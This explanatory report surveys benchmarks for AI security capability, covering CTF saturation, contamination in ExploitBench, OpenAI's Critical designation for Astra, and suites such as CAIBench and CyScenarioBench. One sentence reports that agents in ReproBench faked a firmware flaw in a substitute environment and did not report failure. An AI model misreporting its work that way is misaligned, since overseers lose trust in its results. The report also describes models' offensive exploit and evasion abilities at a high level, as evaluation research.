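# Benchmarks for AI security capability: what a multi-layer test of attack and defence would need to measure

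## What does it mean to measure an AI system's skill at security?

Computer security is the work of keeping computers, and the information on them, under their owners' control. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do a good part of this work when connected to the right tools. They can also break into computers. The companies that build the models test both skills, as do public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023. They mainly use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets testers compare systems. The results help companies decide whether to continue training a model and who may use it, and help governments decide what to tell other organisations to prepare for.

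### Attack and defence on one company network

A manufacturer with two hundred employees might have a public website, an email service, a laptop for each employee, a server that checks passwords, and a small research network where engineers keep unreleased designs. An attacker who wants the designs usually cannot reach them directly from the internet, so the attack proceeds in steps. The attacker first gets into the company's systems, perhaps with an employee's stolen password or through a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its owner never allowed. A working method of using such a flaw is called an exploit. This first step often gives the attacker only the rights of an ordinary user, so the attacker then has to gain privileges, meaning the rights of an administrator. The attacker then moves between machines until one of them can reach the research network,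 and copies the designs. Any step can fail, and the attacker then has to look for another route.

The manufacturer's defenders start earlier, by hardening the network. They install updates, close unneeded services and limit what each account can do. They detect intruders by watching for odd events, such as an accountant's login on an engineer's machine at three in the morning. They then investigate whether the alarm is real and how far the intruder has got, contain the damage by cutting off machines or accounts, and repair what the intruder changed. In December 2026, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave advice covering most of these jobs. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, it told organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, monitor continuously, and be able to isolate compromised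 systems while keeping critical services running.

Defence is awkward to score because a test must also check that the website still works. Otherwise, a defender could stop every attack by switching the website off. On attack, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker who can try thousands of targets cheaply will profit even if most attempts fail. A 5% success rate could therefore be enough for a criminal, although it would be dismal for a tool that repairs software.

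### The kinds of test

Knowledge questions are the easiest test to run. The model answers multiple-choice or short written questions about security, and a program or a person marks the answers. A good score shows that the model knows the facts, but not that it can use them on the manufacturer's network, where the first command may return an error and the second may reveal that the plan was wrong. Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a model can know about cybersecurity and still struggle to make a series of decisions on its own.

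A capture-the-flag challenge (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle in which the model must break something, such as a badly written program, to recover a hidden string called a flag. Marking is automatic because the string is either right or wrong. The flaw is usually a planted vulnerability, one the designers put there on purpose, so they know a solution exists. AI developers have relied on these puzzles. *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (Axios, 2025) reports that OpenAI cited a rise in CTF scores from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November as a sign of where its models were heading. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired its internal CTF set because of saturation, which means the best systems score so high that a test no longer separates them.

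Cyber ranges come closer to testing a whole attack. A range is a simulated network of several machines, and the model has to chain many steps to reach a goal inside it. Ranges differ in how well protected they are and in whether the designers planted a route to the goal. They can also be static, meaning that the target does not respond to the model's actions.

In an attack-and-defence contest, each side must keep its own services running and secure while breaking into the other's. The opponent is an active defender, a person or AI agent that watches the target and responds, so a method that worked in the first hour may fail in the second. Scores depend on the opponent, which makes them harder to compare between events.

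Some tests use real software instead of targets built for the test. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, runs one such suite, called FrontierCyber. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, FrontierCyber gives the model a checkable goal on current, off-the-shelf software or hardware, with no planted vulnerability or prepared route. Success may require finding a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Failure is hard to interpret because nobody knows in advance whether a usable flaw exists.

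Existing benchmarks cover attack and defence unevenly. When Zhuo and colleagues sorted them by skill in February 2026, they found none that tested chaining several exploits together or keeping control of machines after breaking into them. On the defensive side, they found no tests of tracing a fault to its cause or finding flaws across a whole software project.

### Model, harness and token budget

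A language model by itself only reads and writes text. To attack or defend the manufacturer's network, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The harness passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the results, and may keep notes or run several copies of the model in parallel. Testers also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write during one attempt. A small budget can end an attempt while the model is still making progress.

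A score therefore describes a combination of model, harness and budget. For example, Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Anthropic's Claude Mythos finished. A cheap harness then closed the gap. Anyone who had used the original ranking to judge which models were dangerous would have been wrong about most of them.

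### Four claims that people draw from a score

A score such as "nine of ten scenarios solved" matters only as evidence for a claim about the world outside the test. A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is said to measure. People commonly use security scores to support four different claims, and evidence for one can be nearly useless for another.

The simplest claim is that the model can do the task alone. The evidence for it is repeated runs in which people set the goal and then give no further help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in every completed run, without human help and with their safeguards against misuse switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur gives the counts as 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

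Testing whether a model helps novices requires human participants. A straightforward experiment would give two groups of beginners the same cyber range, ordinary tools and internet access, give only one group the model, and compare how far each group got. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes this kind of comparison in its threshold for biological weapons, which refers to assistance that a "novice" could not have had from the tools available in 2021. Its cybersecurity thresholds have no such clause. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, objects that models may greatly strengthen human attackers before they automate anything. In BCS's interview *Securing the age of AI*, GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, says that AI lets more people attempt attacks but that human capability still matters. Neither the commentary nor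 the interview provides measurements of how much models help attackers.

The claim that the model helps defenders depends on whether it helps them find flaws before an attacker does, make repairs that hold without breaking the software, and notice intrusions sooner with a tolerable number of false alarms. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* quotes an NCSC official, Chichester, who said that the British government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find. This testimony concerns only hardening. It doesn't show whether a model can investigate an alarm at the manufacturer or contain an intruder there, and neither does an attack score.

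The fourth claim, that the model would succeed against a defended organisation, requires the most from a test. The attack has to start where a real attacker would, and an active defender has to try to stop it. Zero Energy met neither condition. Mathur reports that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, said the results were no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, although he thought the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones.

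Skill at breaking in and skill at going unnoticed can also change independently. On Irregular's set of short, well-defined tasks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Their evasion scores were nearly the same, at 52% and 51%. A forecast about defended organisations based only on the exploitation scores would have missed how little the two models differed in evasion.

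### A decision that rests on such tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities in its models. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as Critical if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, equipped with tools, it can find zero-days of every severity and develop working exploits for them in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". The second is that it can devise and carry out a novel attack from beginning to end against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

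On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, then unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. Strong preliminary results are enough to say that a level cannot be ruled out, whereas the designation needs evidence that the model meets a condition.

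The framework provides for automated tests as proxies for the capability, and for deeper expert investigations to check them. The decision is a "holistic judgment" with no fixed formula. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published at release, gives numerical marks for several biology tests, such as 36.4% on one about laboratory errors, but its text on the cybersecurity tests gives none. The decision therefore depends heavily on how the definition is worded.

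"Hardened" is the vaguest of these terms. A test would have to state which protections were switched on, and someone would have to check them before the run. When OpenAI's own experts had Astra attack a browser, it built a working chain of exploits in 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the protections in the version people use, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the exploits to the official release. It also broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, however, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and it obtained its own browser result with the sandbox, the layer that confines a compromised web page, turned off. Both findings can be true if the two testers mean different things by "hardened". Outsiders cannot compare the set-ups, because OpenAI withheld product names and detailed configurations to protect systems that may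 still have the flaws.

The framework does not say how many systems count as "many". This matters because OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* had already described the lower level, High, in similar terms, saying that a High model might develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. If that is right, much of the difference between High and Critical lies in how many systems the model can break and how little help it needs. A test would have to draw a broad sample of products and report failures as well as successes. The expert trials describe two successes, one against a browser and one against an operating system. FrontierCyber is broader. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, including 39% of those that Irregular had rated hard and none of the seven in the top class. Whether that amounts to many hardened systems is a matter of judgement,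 and this is the weakest part of the case for the designation. A widely used browser is also not obviously a "critical system" in the way that a power station's controls are, and a test suite would have to sample such controls separately.

The evidence for "without human intervention" is better. The experts who supervised the trials could step in for safety and to validate results, but OpenAI barred them from giving Astra knowledge or ideas or steering its research. Astra had the source code, common research tools, web access and up to 64 subordinate agents. People still chose the targets and noticed that the first browser exploit had worked against an incomplete build. Their request for a second attempt on the right version revealed no technique, but it supplied a check that a lone attacker would have needed the model to make. A strict test would therefore record every human message and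 count a run as unaided only up to the first message that carried information about the target.

Testing the condition about whole operations requires a different trial, with a hardened network, a one-line goal and a starting position outside the network. When OpenAI made its decision, the closest evidence was an Irregular suite of ten long attack scenarios, of which Astra solved nine at least once, with an average success rate of 59%. In Zero Energy, three months later, AISI gave the models an objective without hints, on a network with no planted route, and saw them form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools. CursDeGuvernare reports this behaviour as support for OpenAI's assessment. It is good evidence for "novel" and for working from a high-level goal, but weaker evidence for an attack from beginning to end, because the setup error let the models skip part of the beginning.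 AISI plans to run the next version from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

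## Why do fixed challenge sets no longer tell strong systems apart?

A CTF measures one narrow skill well, such as reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Automatic marking gives a clear result and keeps repetition cheap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Puzzles that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. A single long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

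AISI has 96 of these puzzles, which it now calls narrow cyber tasks, and sorts them into four levels. The lowest suits someone, such as a data analyst, who has a technical job but little security knowledge. The other three correspond to roughly one to three years of security experience (apprentice), three to ten years (practitioner), and more than ten years (expert).

### Saturation

Models soon got much better at the upper levels. On apprentice tasks, the average success rate rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

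In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results on the six puzzles that AISI estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, with only 2.5 million tokens allowed per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt under the same limit, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted it. These results are consistent with the 73%, because AISI chose the six by how long they would take an expert, not by difficulty level, and had received a newer version of Mythos Preview since April.

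AISI deliberately keeps the token limit low, at 2.5 million. Without the low limit, success rates are so high that AISI can no longer estimate how long a task each model can handle. The limit lets the test distinguish between models, but it also means the score partly measures how efficiently they use tokens, because a model that needs 10 million tokens to solve a puzzle fails it at 2.5 million.

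When models score close to 100%, large differences in reliability produce only small differences in score. Suppose two models each attempt 70 puzzles five times, and one fails one attempt in a hundred while the other fails one in a thousand. Over 350 attempts, the first will typically fail three or four times and the second probably not at all, so their scores differ by about one percentage point. Yet if an attack needed a hundred successes in a row, with no retries, the first model would complete it about 37% of the time and the second about 90%.

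Irregular's tests of two OpenAI models show the same effect with real scores. On short network-attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol already averaged 94%, so GPT-6 Astra's 100% was a gain of only six points. On the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular had rated easy, which target real products, Sol succeeded on 14% and Astra on 63%. The network-attack scores alone would have made the two models look nearly equal. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that some recent models had mostly saturated the company's existing task sets, including tasks it had rated hard.

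David Slater co-founded Armadin, a company that tests its customers' defences with AI agents. He told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, 2026) that, with extra training and human expertise, the company's agents had surpassed every public security benchmark within four weeks. He said that by late 2025 Armadin considered those benchmarks "totally saturated". Slater gave no scores, and he has a commercial interest in more realistic testing.

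Published results are less uniform. Cybench, NYU CTF Bench and InterCode-CTF are public puzzle collections from an earlier stage of this work and are now mainly of historical interest. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues still listed best results of 55% on Cybench and 22% on NYU CTF Bench, probably because published results lag behind what private agents can do.

### Contamination

A high score can also overstate a model's skill if the test's problems or solutions were in the model's training data. This is called contamination, and it lets a model reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. The clearest recent case involves ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws into working exploits.

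*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 repaired flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The model receives the repair, which shows where the flaw was, and has to build an exploit for the old version. It earns credit for each of 16 steps. It first has to reach the faulty code and trigger the flaw, for example by crashing the program. It then has to gain control of some memory inside V8, extend that control beyond V8's protective boundary, and finally run code of its choice. The grading program checks the memory steps with new random values each time, so a model cannot pass them by claiming success or reusing an old answer.

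In May 2026, the eight publicly available models in the study routinely reached the faulty code and caused crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one flaw and only when it used OpenAI's harness. Mythos Preview, which was not public, ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. Less than four months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had scored 100%.

Solutions could have reached a training set in several ways. The flaws date from 2024 or later, and each carries a $10,000 reward for the first researcher to submit a working exploit, which gave people a reason to write one and perhaps describe it publicly. Lee and Brumley also published their tasks and the transcripts of the public models' attempts. The transcripts contain few complete exploits, but training on them would still expose a model to the problems.

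Because of this risk, OpenAI built a replacement from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Penligent, a security vendor that repeats OpenAI's launch figures, says these flaws appeared after Astra's stated knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It reports that Astra scored 39.0% on the new set and Sol scored 11.5%. On the original set, they had scored 100% and 78.5%. The new set therefore separates them much better, with Astra succeeding more than three times as often as Sol.

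The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the fall from 100% to 39% does not measure how much of Astra's score came from memory. The two scores may also count different things. Since 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8, the new score must either average repeated attempts or give partial credit. A cleaner comparison would use flaws of similar difficulty from before and after the cutoff. Memory cannot explain everything Astra did, because during the test it found two zero-days and used them in an exploit. These flaws were still unknown, so no published solution could have covered them.

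The replacement will not last either, because its flaws are already public and a model with later training data may have read about them even if OpenAI never releases the test. Testers can keep collecting new flaws, but then they can't compare new results with older ones. OpenAI similarly warns in Astra's system card that new safety test scores are generally not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, because the datasets and graders have changed.

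### What a solved puzzle leaves out

Even a new and difficult puzzle has a guaranteed solution, so a model that finds nothing after an hour must have missed something. On the manufacturer's network, an hour without progress might mean that the server is secure. The attacker then has to decide whether to continue or try another machine, which puzzles don't test. However, removing the guarantee doesn't necessarily make a test hard enough. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, but two models still solved it in every completed run.

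Puzzles also test each skill separately from the steps before and after it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert puzzles but completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in only three of ten runs. AISI also found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on the puzzles as closed models released four months earlier, but on a long attack it matched a model almost seven months older. AISI treats the long-attack comparison as weaker evidence because it has few cyber ranges, but the larger lag is what one would expect if carrying out a long attack were partly a separate ability.

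A puzzle has no opponent, and mistakes have few consequences. An attacker who tried hundreds of passwords at the manufacturer could lock the account and set off an alarm, while the same attempt in a puzzle would only use up some tokens. ExploitBench gives credit for a crash, but a crash on a live server might alert the administrators or disable the service the attacker needed. It also allows unlimited submissions and keeps the credit for a step that the model later fails to repeat. These rules make sense for studying how far a model can get in building an exploit, but are much less suitable for predicting whether an attack would go unnoticed or leave the target running.

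The ranges AISI used to test Mythos Preview had the same weakness. They had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts.

### The CAI contests

Alias Robotics, a Spanish security company, argues from contest results that puzzle competitions are obsolete. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's agent, CAI, performed in five events in 2025. In all five, teams collected flags from separate puzzles and did not attack one another. One of them, Dragos OT, covered operational technology, the computer systems that run industrial equipment.

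| Contest | Field | Solved | Best rank | Final rank | CAI's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs Humans | 163 teams | 19 of 20 flags | 6th | 21st (1st among AI teams) | 3 hours |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 teams | 30 of 77 flags | 22nd | 859th | 3 hours |
| Dragos OT | Over 1,200 teams | 32 of 34 challenges | 1st | 6th | 24 hours |
| Pointer Overflow | 635 teams | 58 challenges | 14th | 21st | 24 hours |
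| Neurogrid | 155 AI teams | 41 of 45 flags | 1st | 1st | Up to 48 hours |

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that fixed-answer capture-the-flag contests now mostly reward speed and computing resources. Security staff, by contrast, have to interpret ambiguous alerts, sort out false alarms and deal with attackers who adapt. Tuning an agent to collect flags may therefore raise its score without making it better at this work. The paper recommends attack-and-defence contests as the new standard and calls for benchmarks that cover several layers of a system.

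One Dragos puzzle, worth 400 points, supports the complaint about speed. Its hint mentioned "string theory". CAI took "string" to mean text, searched the file for readable text and found the flag there, completing the whole task in 6 minutes and 38 seconds.

The company has a stake in these conclusions. It sells subscriptions to alias1, the model at the centre of CAI, and it created CAIBench, the benchmark collection that the paper cites when it calls for multi-layer tests. An outside account, The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, confirms the main results of the first two contests but makes them look less exceptional. In AI vs Humans, four AI agents solved 19 of the 20 puzzles, and the best human teams kept pace with them. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI's 859th place put it in roughly the top tenth of all teams, but only in the top 21% of active teams.

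CAI's rankings are hard to interpret because it stopped before the competitions ended. In Cyber Apocalypse it stopped after 3 of the 72 available hours, so its 22nd place at that point reflects a fast start, and its final place partly reflects that others kept playing. CAI entered Pointer Overflow on day 51 of 64, and the paper's projection is that it would have reached the maximum score about 80 hours after entering. That projection seems optimistic, because CAI solved 44 challenges in its first eight and a half hours but had only 58 when it stopped at 60 hours, with 27% of the challenges still unsolved.

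The pause only partly explains CAI's fall from first to sixth at Dragos. Its score stopped rising after 20.3 hours, before the final pause at hour 24. Two challenges remained, one of which no team solved. The other was worth 1,000 points, and three human teams each finished exactly 1,000 points ahead of CAI. They had probably solved a puzzle that CAI could not, so the contest was still measuring a difference in ability among the top teams.

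Neurogrid is also poor evidence that puzzles have stopped separating strong agents, because its AI entrants differed widely in speed. CAI scored 10,517 points in 64 minutes, while a competitor needed more than 24 hours to reach that level. The paper later presents this gap as an advantage over human teams, but the event had no human teams, so the slower competitor was another AI entrant. Some of the gap may reflect endurance, because CAI's builders had improved its ability to recover from errors and keep running.

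These contests show that a well-built agent can collect most of the available flags very quickly, though the remaining puzzles may still measure something. The contests provide no direct evidence for the proposed replacement, because CAI did not face an opponent who attacked or defended in any of them. Adding more layers also needs its own justification, because a suite could include firmware, networks and cloud services and still consist entirely of static puzzles, which would saturate in the same way.

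### What fixed sets can still do

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues would keep the puzzles as regression tests, repeated checks that a new version of a system has not lost an old ability. An unchanged set suits this purpose because any change in the score must come from the model, the harness or chance. For example, a developer who adds safeguards to a model could rerun the puzzles to see whether the model has become worse at legitimate security work.

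Fixed sets also remain useful for models below the leading group. In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones, using 70 of its 96 puzzles, chosen to allow comparison with earlier results. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. The gap matters to defenders because developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model or monitor every copy once people have downloaded it. If AISI had replaced its puzzles every few months, it would have had to rerun all the older models to make this comparison.

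The other use is diagnosing where models are weak. Irregular's short tasks showed that evasion was the weak skill of both OpenAI models. ExploitBench's graded steps showed where the public models stopped. They could trigger flaws, and several gained some control over memory inside V8, but only GPT-5.5 got past V8's protective boundary, on a single flaw. A single pass-or-fail result would not have shown how far the others got.

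Long attacks make such weaknesses harder to locate. Mythos Preview at first failed Cooling Tower, AISI's range for operational technology, because it got stuck in the office IT part of the network, so the failure was little evidence of its skill with industrial systems. A few separate puzzles on industrial equipment would have tested that skill directly.

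## Which layers should a benchmark suite cover?

A "multi-layer" suite of security tests covers several target layers, which are the parts of a computer system under test. These include firmware (the software built into a device), operating systems, applications, networks, identity (accounts and the servers that check them), cloud services, and the people who use them. "Multi-layer" can also refer to task levels, which range from a single skill to a chain of steps to a whole operation against an opponent, or to roles, where the model attacks, defends, or does both at once.

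A suite can be broad in one of these respects and lack another entirely. A set of static puzzles, for example, could cover many layers without testing how a model responds to a changing system. AISI's 32-step attack on a company network tests a long sequence of actions, but it doesn't test defence.

The task level alone can change a score greatly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong et al., 2026) reviews 81 papers on agents that attack systems to test them. One benchmark in the survey, CyberGym-E2E, has 920 tasks based on flaws in open-source software. Agents succeeded 82.3% of the time when they only had to write a repair, but 7.6% of the time when they also had to find the flaw and prove it by crashing the program. A suite with only the repair tasks would not have shown how poor these agents were at finding and proving flaws.

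### CAIBench

In October 2025, Alias Robotics published a collection of tests that covers both attack and defence. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) describes five categories of tests and rates the hands-on tasks from one star, for beginners, to five, for elite specialists.

| Category | Size | Score | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | About 14,500 questions in three sets | Share of correct answers | 61–89% |
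| Privacy | 78 texts containing personal details | Details correctly removed, missed or wrongly removed | Best model removed 42% of the details |
| Puzzles | 23 basic, 38 from Cybench, 27 on robots, 29 from AutoPenBench | Share solved in one attempt | Basic 45–75%, Cybench 10–46%, robots 22%, AutoPenBench not reported |
| Cyber ranges | 10 ranges with 14 challenges | Share solved in one attempt | 30–60% |
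| Attack-and-defence contests | 10 machines | Points against an opponent | Wins on 20–40% of machines |

CAIBench has about a hundred quiz questions for every hands-on task. Two of its ten cyber ranges also appear among its basic puzzles. The paper describes the ranges as networks in which the model has to move between machines, but its list of the techniques each range requires doesn't include such movement.

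The contests are the most original part. Two teams receive identical copies of a vulnerable service, and each runs one attacking agent and one defending agent for 20 minutes. Stealing an ordinary user's flag earns 100 points, and stealing the administrator's flag earns 200. Every 60 seconds, a program checks that each service works and still has its flags. A team gains 13 points for a pass, loses 5 for a fault or an outage, and loses 10 for a damaged flag. A team whose service passes every check therefore earns about 260 points, almost as much as the 300 for stealing both flags.

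These defence points reward availability more than protection. An opponent can read a flag without changing it, so a team can lose both flags and still collect every defence point. A defender who does nothing also collects them, unless the attacker damages the service. Good defence mainly reduces the points the opponent wins, which also depend on how strong the opponent is.

The headline results are also hard to compare. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues contrast scores of about 70% or more on knowledge tests with 20–40% "success" in the contests. The contest figure is the share of machines on which a model beat its opponent. GPT-5, for example, won on four machines, lost on two and tied on four against alias1, the company's own model. Two flawless models would tie every time and score 0%, so the contest figure doesn't measure how much worse models are at contests than at knowledge tests. The match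 records are better evidence of weakness. They show that the teams captured few flags and that their services often failed.

The 22% on robots comes from alias1 alone, which solved six of the 27 challenges. It failed all six challenges rated suitable for beginners and solved only ones rated harder. Several of the beginner challenges involve ROS, software that passes messages between a robot's parts. Most of the solved ones involve default passwords or missing login checks, which are common on ordinary computers too. This pattern fits the paper's explanation that training data contains little robot-specific material, but it also suggests that the difficulty ratings are unreliable.

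The results are also out of date. The best Cybench score in the paper is 46%, but Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a top score of 82% for November 2025, only a month later. The paper's claim that CAI scored more than 2.6 times as many contest points as the next best agent deserves particular caution. It compares CAI's best scores from four matches with each rival's score from a single match, all on two of the easiest machines.

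CAIBench's coverage is uneven. It includes robots, which few suites do, but the models only attack them. The models both attack and defend only in the contests, where all ten machines run web applications. The paper lists cloud services and internet-connected devices as areas to add.

### CyScenarioBench

The suite of ten long scenarios that Irregular used to test Astra has a different structure. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, published as a working draft in December 2025, describes three nested levels. A task-level test checks one skill, such as adjusting a piece of attack code. A path-level test follows one branch of an attack through several steps. A campaign-level test includes obstacles, incomplete information and several possible routes.

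Attack trees connect these levels. An attack tree breaks the attacker's goal down into the things that must happen first. At the manufacturer, copying the designs might require both a machine that can reach the research network and an account that may read the files. The machine could be either an engineer's laptop or a backup server, so these are alternative branches. Each branch has its own preconditions: an engineer's password for the laptop, and administrator rights for the server. The tree can also include constraints, such as a rule that locks the account after five wrong passwords, which closes that branch.

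Testers can use such a tree to judge the model's decisions as well as the final result. A model ignores a precondition if it tries to open the research files before reaching a suitable machine, and it blocks its own route if it locks the only useful account. Irregular records when a model chooses the wrong branch, makes a plan that leads to a dead end, or tries a step that is impossible in the current state of the network.

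Alternative branches also let a benchmark test whether a model can recover from failure. Suppose a campaign has two routes of four steps each, and the model completes each step 90% of the time. It will finish a given route about 66% of the time. If it can recognise a failure and switch to the other route, its chance of success rises to about 88%, provided the two routes fail independently. A test with only one route would not measure this ability.

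Irregular builds its scenarios from real incidents. It maps the attackers' decisions, and the conditions they faced, as a tree and builds a new environment around it. Some scenarios cover the people layer by including simulated employees whose wariness depends on their job, or meeting recordings from which the model has to extract login details. Monitoring tools respond to the attacker's actions, so the targets are not entirely static.

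Its gaps are different from CAIBench's. The model is always the attacker, and ten scenarios can cover only a few of the routes through a real organisation. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination, so outsiders cannot check whether the simulated employees behave like real ones. The company acknowledges that it measures the build-up of errors only coarsely and does not yet fully test several models working together. It says the benchmark can show how much a model helps novices, but describes no trial with them.

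### Which combinations have tests

Surveys rarely sort benchmarks by target layer. He et al. divide 19 attack benchmarks into eight puzzle sets, six sets of real or planted flaws, and five broader scenarios, which is closer to sorting by task level. Zhuo et al. sort theirs by skill. Arranging these benchmarks by layer and adding newer work shows the gaps in coverage.

Recent attack tests cover layers that older puzzles mostly missed. *ReproBench* (2026) gives an agent only the public catalogue number of a firmware flaw. The agent has to identify the product, rebuild a working copy of its software and reproduce the flaw. When rebuilding was difficult, agents often imitated the flaw in a substitute environment instead of reporting failure. In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) ran ten attack scenarios involving flaws common in internet-connected devices. *CTFExplorer* (2026) puts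 several web targets in one environment, so the agent has to decide where to focus.

For the identity layer, *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) describes a test on a deliberately vulnerable practice network of five machines running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing company accounts. The replication report *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2026) describes a similar test in which the agent starts from a machine inside the network.

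On the defensive side, *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tests whether models can find traces of an attacker in raw Windows event logs. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can judge if a flaw in a third-party software component is exploitable in the product that uses it. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026) evaluates investigations in cloud systems. It also cites SecRespond and SIR-Bench, which test the response to an intrusion, and Sola-Visibility-ISPM, which tests oversight of accounts and permissions.

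| Target layer | Attack: one skill | Attack: chain of steps | Defence | Both roles at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware and devices | CAIBench's robot puzzles | *ReproBench*; Swinea and colleagues | None found | None found |
| Operating system | ExploitGym; Got Root | CAIBench's ranges | Chona and colleagues | CAIBench's contests |
| Application | CVE-Bench; CyberGym; ExploitBench | *CTFExplorer* | PrimeVul; SEC-bench; CyberGym-E2E; *VEX-Bench* | CAIBench's contests |
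| Network | A few Cybench puzzles | PACEbench | None found | None found |
| Identity | None found | dos Santos; *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* | Sola-Visibility-ISPM | None found |
| Cloud | None found | None found | *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* | None found |
| People | None found | CyScenarioBench (private) | SecEval's questions on phishing | None found |
| Several layers in one test | Not applicable | CyScenarioBench and AISI's ranges (private) | SecRespond; SIR-Bench | None found |

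"None found" means that neither survey nor any of the newer papers offers a public test for that combination, though one may exist. The people row is the least certain because both surveys concentrate on technical attacks and could easily have missed research on phishing. The gap in cloud attack is more striking because so many organisations keep their data in the cloud. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for faulty settings in a copy of its own cloud platform and fixed several real problems, but this was a defensive case study without a fixed set of tasks that another tester could repeat.

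The shortage of defensive tests is easy to exaggerate. Only two of the 81 papers that He and colleagues reviewed concern defence, but their selection rules excluded papers on intrusion detection unless they also covered attack. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues wrote in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (May 2026) that benchmarks focused almost exclusively on attack or on the safety of the agent itself, but that claim looks too strong given the defensive tests in the table.

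Existing tests leave a narrower gap in coordinated defence. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) notes that each test covers a particular defensive task, such as extracting warning signs from threat reports. The paper's proposed benchmark, SOC-bench, would combine five tasks and leave the model to work out how they depend on one another.

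A benchmark can cover a layer but be too hard or too easy to distinguish between agents. In PACEbench, every agent tested scored zero on targets behind a web application firewall, which filters suspicious requests. Scores on CAIBench's basic puzzles are close to the maximum.

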